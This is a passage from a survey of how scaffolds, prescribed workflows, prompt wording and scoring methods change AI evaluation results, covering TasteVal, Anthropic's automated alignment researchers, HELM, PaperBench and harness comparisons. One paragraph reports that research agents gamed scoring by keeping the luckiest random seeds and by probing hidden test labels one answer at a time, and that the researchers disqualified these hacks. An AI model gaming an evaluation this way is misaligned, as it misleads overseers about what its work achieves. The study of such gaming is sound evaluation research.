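Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the split itself holds models back by letting Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone on all eight tasks, with six runs per task. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. They found no evidence that the split hurts performance, but the data are also consistent with a 31% loss or a 67% gain from it, so the test does not show that the two set-ups are equivalent.

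The choice of model also limits this check. Opus 4.8 is also the Coder, so the split gave it a programmer of about its own ability. A model that programs worse than the Coder would probably gain from the split, and one that programs better might lose. The design intends this effect, but it means a TasteVal score does not predict how well a model would do the same research alone.

The oldest models needed an additional guardrail. Most Researchers work in a minimal scaffold with a command line, web search, a tool for opening web pages and a tool for waiting until an experiment ends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B could not use such tools reliably over long runs, so Jaffe and Sherburn gave them a simpler scaffold in which the model only writes experiment descriptions. In each turn, the model receives the task and the history of earlier experiments, proposes the next one, and gets back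 a result or a rejection.

If the simpler scaffold gave these models an advantage, a comparison across generations would understate progress. Jaffe and Sherburn report, without giving numbers, that o1 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models, performed equally well in both scaffolds in preliminary experiments. This result suggests that the simpler scaffold does not make a model better at designing experiments, but o1 and o3 could already manage the standard tools. GPT-4 could not, so it would probably have scored lower than 0.03 in the standard scaffold. The trend since December 2025 avoids this problem because all the models in it used the standard scaffold.

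Scoring is a less obvious guardrail that may matter more. In the normal tasks, the Researcher can get a reliable score for every attempt, whereas real researchers often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores, the validation data and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts still had the scores, so these multipliers may understate how the models would do against people under the same conditions.

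The transcripts show that without the scores, the two models almost always put together their own test data. Opus 5.0 frequently used public datasets that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that data often predicted the test scores poorly. Choosing a good measure is a research skill that the normal version of TasteVal does not test.

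### Anthropic's researchers without a workflow

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that could organize their own research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The agents could propose ideas, analyse data and train models in any order, and they shared findings and code.

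The problem itself was tightly fixed. The researchers chose both models, the data and the measure of success, and supplied code for training and for several existing methods. The measure was

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training with the weak teacher's help, and the best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. A result of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

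Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. This is an impressive result on the fixed problem, but the agents had far more working time and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Some also cheated by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such hacks.

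The methods transferred only partly to new data. The best recovered 0.94 of the gap on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset. Another recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

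That trial did not test the method behind the 0.97. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top performers and identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They also suspect that they used Sonnet 4 badly, because the method needs the strong model's own preferences as a signal and they tried only one simple way of obtaining them. Still, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models. Keeping the data and models fixed makes research easier to score, but it also gives an agent days to find methods that work only on them.

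Each agent did get a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Another team of nine, given no such directions, soon converged on a few ideas, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score, though still almost triple the human result. This supports giving agents different starting points, but the agents in each team shared their findings, so the experiment amounts to one run of each version.

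### A prescribed loop in the August study

Anthropic's next study did prescribe a workflow. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, in small models. Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each research agent then repeated a fixed loop. It read the survey and the latest results, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it. A monitor had to approve the code before the agent could train the model for about 30 minutes and submit it for scoring.

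The agents made progress on all ten behaviours that Chen and colleagues chose. Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, averaged over several benchmarks. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flawed rewards. The top method for each behaviour also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Agents can therefore get good results with a prescribed loop, but the researchers did not run them without it. Comparing these scores with those from the April study would not show the loop's effect, because that study used a different model, problem and measure.

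The August study includes a controlled test of research directions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with an idea from an experienced human researcher and 30 without one. Both groups reached similar scores. The researchers also tested teams of five agents on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one shared idea and seven received five different ideas. The teams without human ideas scored slightly higher, but the differences were within the uncertainty.

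The starting directions that helped in April were vague and steered the agents away from each other, while the August ideas were detailed methods that an agent had to implement first. Every August run also had the literature survey, so a human idea added less new information. The five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

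Restricting the method itself had a much larger effect. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited the kind of training and the data that the agents could use:

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Any permitted training method and data | 26.4% |
| Training on example answers plus self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Training on example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
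| Training on example answers, any permitted data | 4.5% |

In self-distillation, the model learns to match the output probabilities of a reference copy of itself. Each row is a single run, so the small difference between the last two rows means little, but the gap between them and the first row is much larger. With example answers alone, the agents made good progress on one benchmark but almost none on another, and the scoring formula heavily penalizes uneven progress. Unlike the list of vetted datasets, this restriction removed the choices that worked best.

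The same kind of limit lowered results less in a trial on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by creating training data, but it could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it produced a version that scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is much closer to practical use than that of the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the tasks differed. Sonnet 5 could test each attempt on the commercial model itself, whereas the April researchers had to transfer a method that agents had developed on small models. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also already received some alignment training.

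### The claim that workflows hold agents back

Wen and colleagues tried a workflow in which the agents always proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a brief test, trained fully and analysed the results, in that order. They report that the agents did better without it, and that "less imposed structure leads to better performance". Without the workflow, an agent with a doubtful idea would first run a small experiment and begin full training only if the idea held up. In its announcement, Anthropic put the point more strongly, writing that too much structure "hurt their progress badly".

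The explanation is plausible, but no published controlled comparison supports the claim. The claim comes from logs the researchers kept while developing the system. They call these findings preliminary, say they did not validate them at full scale, and do not report scores for the fixed workflow or the number of runs.

The August study doesn't show how agents would score without the loop, because every run included it. Chen and colleagues removed only some supporting parts of the scaffold, in the sycophancy test. The score after 150 attempts fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents could not see each other's results, and rose from 23.3% to 29.4% when they had no internet access but kept a saved literature review. Each figure comes from one run, and the researchers say repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these changes.

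Curation-Bench comes closer. Requiring evidence apparently lowered the score, while requiring adaptation may have raised it. But even the open prompt lists seven steps, from reading the instructions to writing a note about each run. The experiment therefore compares a loose workflow with stricter ones, and no agent worked without a workflow.

A rule about the process can also leave the agent free to choose its steps. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn tried a scaffold that kept Opus 5.0 working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. The model searched the literature more widely and predicted results more often. Its estimated efficiency was 1.38 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain is uncertain.

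Wen and colleagues could test their claim by giving one team the fixed workflow and letting another organize its own work, the same design they used for starting directions. They would need several teams of each kind, because nine agents that share findings do not provide nine independent results.

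## How the wording of the prompt changes the result

The optional guides in Curation-Bench added text to the agent's prompt but did not change its tools or its loop. People call any such change prompt engineering, a term that covers four different things.

Layout is the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and labels around the content. In the tobacco-tax test, the evaluator could write "Dataset:" or "DATASET –" in front of each list entry. Both labels give the model the same information, but a language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so even a meaningless change can make a different answer more likely.

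Instructions about the task specify what the evaluator wants, such as which countries the claim covers or whether "the data cannot settle this" counts as an answer. Without them, a model may do good work on the wrong question. Instructions about how to work, such as planning first, reasoning step by step or checking the result, change how much work the model does before it answers.

In an automatic search, a program tries many prompts on sample questions and keeps the one with the highest score. That prompt may differ from the original in layout and in both kinds of instructions, and part of the difference in score may be due to chance.

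### Layout changes that mean nothing

In 2023, a prompt's layout alone could decide which model scored higher in a comparison. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the same worked examples in the same order. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, though over many more layouts. The gaps persisted with larger models and more worked examples.

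Using the same prompt layout for every model did not make comparisons fair, because a layout that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other model led by at least 2 points in another layout about 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

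Sclar and colleagues got most of these results by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the permitted answers and counting the most probable one as its choice. When they had the model write its answer instead, a program accepted only replies that began with the expected text, and the gaps between layouts were even larger.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format. They scored the replies both with the usual rigid methods and with another model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with rigid scoring, a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard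 deviation was 0.5 points with the judge model.

The ranking of the models also became more stable. A rank correlation is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, this comparison changed how the models answered as well as how they were graded, because the rigid method ranked probabilities while the judge graded written replies. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, however, rigid scoring by a program that recognized equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

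The judge did not remove all of the sensitivity. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same verdict with all 12 templates, but on GPQA-Diamond only 52% did. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness holds for most of the average scores, but not for many of the individual hard questions.

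Gringras found two more errors in scoring programs. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, and a program could mistake an option mentioned in that reasoning for the final answer. Taking the last marked answer in each reply raised the model's accuracy on the bias test BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a separate trial of commercial agent toolkits, a program looking for a single capital letter read the pronoun "I" as an answer. This inflated the gap between a toolkit that produced long replies and one that produced single letters, from 15 points to 48. Anyone who saw only the scores could have blamed the toolkits' prompts for the whole gap.

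A model judge avoids such errors but needs its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge could remove the benchmark's sensitivity to wording and still be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each chose the better of two answers under two instructions with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both instructions for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven of ten. Ten questions are very few, and choosing between two answers is harder than comparing a reply with a known solution. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with another model, the results barely changed, but they did not vary the judge's prompt in that check.

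Some newer results still show large effects. *MemToC* (2026) tests what small open models do when a tool's answer conflicts with what they remember. How often a model kept its own answer varied by 7 to 15 points across three wordings of the question, and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate with one wording and the lowest with another. Removing a one-sentence instruction that the model could not call the tool again lowered the rate at which it followed a correct tool by 9.3 points, although the instruction contained no information about the tool's reliability.

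By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that paraphrasing 262 prompts that asked models what they would deal with first caused no statistically reliable shift in four models' answers. Other models had checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning. But the study measured preferences rather than skill, and failing to find an effect is weaker evidence of stability than passing an equivalence test. Together, the results suggest that careful scoring removes most of the extreme swings seen in 2023, but that results for small models and hard questions remain sensitive to wording.

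### The same question a hundred times

An average can also stay the same while individual answers change a great deal. For the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 100 times with each of four prompts. The baseline prompt specified the form of the answer, another left that instruction out, and the other two began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

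On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points higher with one of these openings than with the other. On another question, the difference was 63 points in the opposite direction. The researchers picked out the largest differences afterwards, but with 100 runs per prompt, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 25 points on any of the 198 questions. Over the whole set, the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, and the only significant difference was 6.6 points in favour of "please", for GPT-4o mini at one of three pass marks.

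Meincke and colleagues ran each question 100 times and set three pass marks, counting a question as solved if at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 runs were correct. At a pass mark of 100, removing the instruction about the form of the answer lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1. At a pass mark of 51, neither score changed significantly. The instruction therefore made the models more consistent but didn't help them solve more questions in a majority of runs, possibly because a model told to state its answer in a fixed sentence does so at once, whereas a model that reasons freely can reason differently in each run.

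The pass mark affected scores more than any of the wordings did. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o solved 17.7 percentage points more of the questions at a pass mark of 51 than at 100. An evaluator who runs each question once cannot distinguish a model that reliably answers half the questions correctly from one that answers every question correctly half the time.

### What fixed prompts cost on HELM

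Telling a model how to work can also raise the average. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks from Stanford, typically tests all models with one fixed prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared HELM's usual prompt, which does not ask for reasoning, with four alternatives on seven of its benchmarks. The first alternative put the same instruction into a new template, and the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other two used automatic searches, one that selected worked examples and one that also rewrote the instructions.

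| Model | HELM's usual prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best of the five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The usual prompt understated scores by about 6 points on average, mostly because it didn't ask the model to reason. The new template alone raised the average from 60.5% to 61.4%, step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2%, and automatic prompt searches raised it to 66.3%. The searches also made each prompt about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens longer, mostly by adding worked examples.

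The rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best prompt. Picking the best of five prompts after seeing the test scores favours lucky results, but the three reversals that Aali and colleagues describe also appear when every model gets the same step-by-step prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 7.6 points ahead, which is more than the uncertainty in the scores. The other two reversals are less certain. On a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 21.0% to 35.3% and passed o3 Mini by 1.1 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Claude clearly caught up but was not necessarily better.

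o3 Mini gained the least, probably because it is a reasoning model and works through problems without a request to do so. Most leading models now do the same, so a fixed prompt should cost them less than it cost GPT-4o. The step-by-step prompt that Gringras tried, for instance, made little difference to most of the newer models in that test. But HELM's replies had a limit of under 200 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and with a higher limit the benefit might have been larger.

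Step-by-step reasoning also made the other prompt choices matter less. On the medical calculations, Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% over three prompts without reasoning, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With reasoning, it averaged 21.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

### Tuning a prompt without tuning it to the test

An automatic search can produce an impressive score even if it finds nothing. Suppose that a model would get 70% with any of 20 prompts if it had unlimited questions, and that the evaluator tries each prompt on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

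√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

If chance affects the scores independently, the best of 20 will on average lie 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

0.70 + 1.87 × 0.046 ≈ 0.79

The winning prompt appears to raise the score by 9 points but has no real effect. In a real search, the prompts are usually tested on the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the false gain is smaller.

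A prompt's content can also fit the sample too closely. Many search programs show a language model the questions that the current prompt got wrong and ask for a better prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) notes that the model could copy or paraphrase those questions in the new prompt. The score would then partly reflect answers stored in the prompt.

An evaluator can test a revised prompt fairly by dividing the questions into three sets. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), a program ran the current prompt on a training set, collected the errors and had a model write new versions. It scored these on a validation set and kept the best. After up to three rounds, it ran the chosen prompt on a test set that the search had not used. The test score is a fair estimate because the prompt was not selected for lucky results on those questions.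 The estimate is no longer fair if the evaluator sees the score and then revises the prompt.

Part of the accuracy gained by tuning a prompt usually carries over to held-out questions. Across 17 tuned prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions but 5.2 on the test questions, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. On MMLU, 2.6 of the 2.9 points carried over, compared with 8.9 of 15.0 on the other benchmarks.

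Very small validation sets make the choice of prompt unreliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two tuned prompts each got 16 of 24 validation examples right, but one scored 8.3 points higher than the other on 120 held-out examples. A small set can still lead to a useful prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also used only 24 validation tasks, and the resulting prompt raised the agent's average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about topics not used in the search. The gain on the validation tasks was larger, which the paper attributes to selection on a small, noisy sample.

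Aali and colleagues also searched for prompts without using the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, they had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, and the more elaborate search method, MIPROv2, is meant for at least 200. The prompt it found for Llama 3.3 scored 56.5% on the held-out test questions, compared with 64.7% for HELM's usual prompt and 68.5% for the step-by-step prompt. The small sample may have caused the low score, but a single search isn't enough to prove it.

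A held-out set protects against luck on particular questions, but it usually comes from the same source as the questions used to tune the prompt. *TextReg* (2026) describes how a tuned prompt can do well on held-out questions but get worse on harder or slightly different tasks. Such prompts tend to grow longer as the search adds narrow instructions for individual cases. To measure a skill in general, an evaluator therefore also needs questions from another source.

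### PaperBench's two agents

People who tune prompts by hand face the same risk, and they may also choose wording that helps one model and hurts another. Both problems arose in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early OpenAI test of AI research ability. The researchers asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch in up to 12 hours. A model graded each attempt against a detailed list of requirements that the researchers had developed with the papers' authors.

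The first agent, BasicAgent, used a minimal scaffold with a tool for ending the task. The researchers adjusted its prompt after trials on a small subset of the test papers. Most models still stopped early, often after writing that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which made the models keep working in small steps.

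| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with BasicAgent, but o1 led by 8.3 points with IterativeAgent. Which model appeared better at this work therefore depended on the agent, and publishing only one set of results would have hidden this.

IterativeAgent changed both the prompt and the scaffold. The prompt had a new system message and an instruction, repeated at every call, to take only the next step. The scaffold no longer included the tool for ending the task, so the agent had to use all its time. The scaffold also sent a standard message whenever the model replied without using a tool.

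Starace and colleagues did not test these parts separately. They suspect that the new prompt suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept BasicAgent's prompt and only removed the early exit. They observed that Claude rarely stopped early, so a ban on stopping is unlikely to explain its loss, which fits the first suspicion. For o1, either part could have kept the model working, because the researchers report that the instruction to take one step at a time already made early stopping much less likely.

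The longer work also improved only one part of the task. With the persistent agent, o1's score for writing the required code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score for running the code went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a change within the uncertainty. Neither agent got o1 to match any of the papers' results. Tripling the time limit to 36 hours raised o1's overall score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

### Stronger instructions with the same number of calls

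An experiment by Gringras comes closer to separating the effect of the prompt from that of the scaffold. Six models answered 300 BBQ questions in a direct call and in three versions of a four-call chain. The three versions differed only in how strongly their instructions told the model to look for bias. A parallel experiment used 300 TruthfulQA questions and told the model to look for misconceptions instead.

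| Model | BBQ, direct call | BBQ, minimal instructions | BBQ, aggressive instructions | BBQ change, minimal to aggressive | TruthfulQA change, minimal to aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.0% | −1.0 pp | +1.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 94.0% | 89.7% | −4.3 pp | +4.7 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 93.0% | 87.7% | −5.3 pp | +8.4 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 79.7% | −9.6 pp | +7.4 pp |
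| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | 91.0% | 79.0% | −12.0 pp | +12.0 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 89.3% | 66.7% | −22.6 pp | +10.3 pp |

The aggressive chain lowered accuracy on BBQ by 2.3 to 22.0 points compared with a direct call, but it also used more calls. The minimal and aggressive chains differ only in wording, and accuracy was 1.0 to 22.6 points lower with the aggressive chain. The minimal chain stayed within 4 points of the direct call for every model, so on BBQ the extra calls mattered much less than their wording.

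Most of the loss came from questions that the passage does answer. On these, the share of replies saying that the answer could not be determined rose from 9.4% in direct calls to 31.6% with aggressive instructions, and Mistral's accuracy fell by 44 points. The instructions apparently made the models less likely to name anyone, as the critic did in the main scaffold comparison. On TruthfulQA, where the tempting answer is usually a popular error, similar pressure helped every model. The same sort of instruction can therefore appear to raise or lower a model's ability, depending on whether cautious answers score well on the benchmark.

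Gringras presents these figures as descriptive and did not run the planned statistical tests. The change for Opus amounts to three questions out of 300 on each benchmark, which could easily be chance, but the changes for Mistral and DeepSeek are far larger. The number of calls also affected scores more on TruthfulQA than on BBQ. Llama 4 rose from 69.0% with a direct call to 79.3% with the minimal chain, before any strong wording was added. More than half of its total gain of 18.7 points therefore came with the chain, and comparing only the direct call and the aggressive version would have attributed the whole gain to the wording.

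## Taking the scaffold away from agents

Researchers measure what an elaborate scaffold, the software around the model, contributes to an agent by replacing it with a minimal one and keeping the model and tasks the same. Some have found differences of more than 40 percentage points, and others almost none.

### Early estimates

In 2024, METR, a research organization that tests how well AI models work on their own, estimated how much ability a simple test might miss. It ran agents based on GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as programming puzzles and questions that require web research. The simplest scaffold offered only a command line and Python. With it, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before post-training (further training that teaches a model to follow instructions) and 30% of the time afterwards. METR reports the gain as 26 points.

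METR then added tools for browsing and editing files to the scaffold, and had the model propose eight actions at each step, from which a second model trained on human ratings chose the best. The success rate rose another 8 points, to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once the developer has trained the model well. But two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a poor scaffold could easily make a model look less capable than it is.

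Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger gap. In their figures, cited by Starace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. One possible reason this gap is larger than METR's 8 points is that developers can tune a scaffold to a well-known public benchmark, whereas METR did not use its tasks to develop its scaffold.

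### Studies that found large differences

In Starace's own study of GAIA, the largest gap between scaffolds came from Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56% correctly in an ordinary agent loop (ReAct) and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. On these questions, the five models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in the ordinary loop and 9 in the divided scaffold. Attempts that hit a tool error still produced a correct answer 38% of the time in the loop and 57% in the divided scaffold.

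*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven widely used scaffolds on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data and reporting the results. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst, on a 100-point scale with partial credit. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run locally, averaged 65.1 in a scaffold called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

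Published scores differ even more between scaffolds. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 pairs of results with the same model and benchmark but different scaffolds. The median gap was 15.6 points, and 70% of the pairs were at least 10 points apart. The largest gap was for OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 6% of the tasks in a small version of SWE-bench Verified with a general-purpose scaffold and 54% with SWE-agent, the early scaffold with guardrails for editing code. *Pairing Matters* (2026) covers 18 combinations of model and coding scaffold and reports gaps of up to 44 points for the same model.

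### Studies that found small differences

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, included a control that most such comparisons lack, a rerun of the same model in the same scaffold. The two Shandong University researchers used the minimal mini-swe-agent and two full products, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified and analysed its 45 hardest tasks separately. The table shows how many of those tasks five of the models solved in each run.

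| Model | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |

No scaffold was best for every model. Opus 5.5 did about equally well in all three, although its own developer makes Claude Code.

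Four models also ran on the remaining tasks, 445 of which could be scored. On average, their scores in Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. That interval excludes an average difference of 2 points, which is the kind of evidence an equivalence test requires. The limits are looser for individual models, where eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds excluded a difference of more than 5 points.

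Two models were clear exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the others.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared two AI companies' scaffolds with deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with many companies' models. The 80 tasks came from private software and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. The 95% intervals for these differences are −10.0 to +7.5 points for Claude and −4.4 to +6.9 points for GPT-5.5, so each company's scaffold could be several points better or worse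 than the neutral one.

In February 2026, METR tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds understated what models can do. It measured time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than in METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5% of them.

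One possible reason is that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although there was no user.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested models on accounting tasks with a simple loop and with a scaffold from Ramp, a financial software company. Ramp's scaffold raised the scores of eight models by an average of 1.2 points, or 0.3 without one outlier.

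Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found score gaps of 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They ran each of two models once per scaffold. Their separate count of failures implies slightly lower scores and a largest gap of 10 points. Their main finding is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

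The factor of 40 may mostly reflect how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's totals average about 750 tokens per turn with one model and 560 with the other, which is very low for an agent that normally resends its history with each call. On different tasks, Yao and colleagues recorded 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode. Liu and Han calculated costs from token counts and found that the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with another.

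### Unequal tools and faulty connections

Part of the disagreement comes from comparisons that changed more than the scaffold's structure. Starace's two structured scaffolds had web search and a text editor, while the ordinary loop had a web browser and no text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus therefore combines the effect of planning and review with the effect of different tools. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools and gave Opus about the same benefit, so the study cannot show how much of the gap came from structure.

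Comparing only the two structured scaffolds avoids this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.0% of the harder questions when it wrote a plan and then carried it out, compared with 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 23% of the easier questions with the written plan, clearly fewer than with either other scaffold. Structure alone can matter, but whether the written plan helped or hurt depended on the model.

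Missing tools also explain part of Qwen's 39-point gap in Harness-Bench. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, and 68 of those calls were for a file-reading tool, which OpenCode has. Other models read files through Goose's command line instead. The failed calls affected only 33 tasks, so they cannot account for the whole gap. In some other tasks, Qwen worked out the key decisions but never wrote a plan or produced the required files.

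Removing a tool may barely change a strong model's score. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45 hard ones, changed by at most one.

The software that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can matter more than the scaffold. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected the OpenClaw scaffold to 350 software tasks in two ways, using the same model, GLM 5.1. In the simpler version, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a strict format that lists the lines to add and remove. The grading program could not apply 69.1% of these patches, and the model solved 19.3% of the tasks. In the full version, the model edited the files and the test software produced the patch, which raised the score to 71.2%. Someone who saw only the first score could easily have blamed OpenClaw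 or GLM 5.1.

Fixing the connections did not eliminate the differences between scaffolds. Zheng and colleagues ran seven scaffolds three times with each of three models. The best and worst scaffolds were 10.2 points apart for GLM 5.1 and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points apart for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model. But GenericAgent, a very economical scaffold, came last with every model, and a scaffold developed from it always came second to last. The gaps among the other five were about half as large, at 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points respectively.

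### Published pairs and controlled runs

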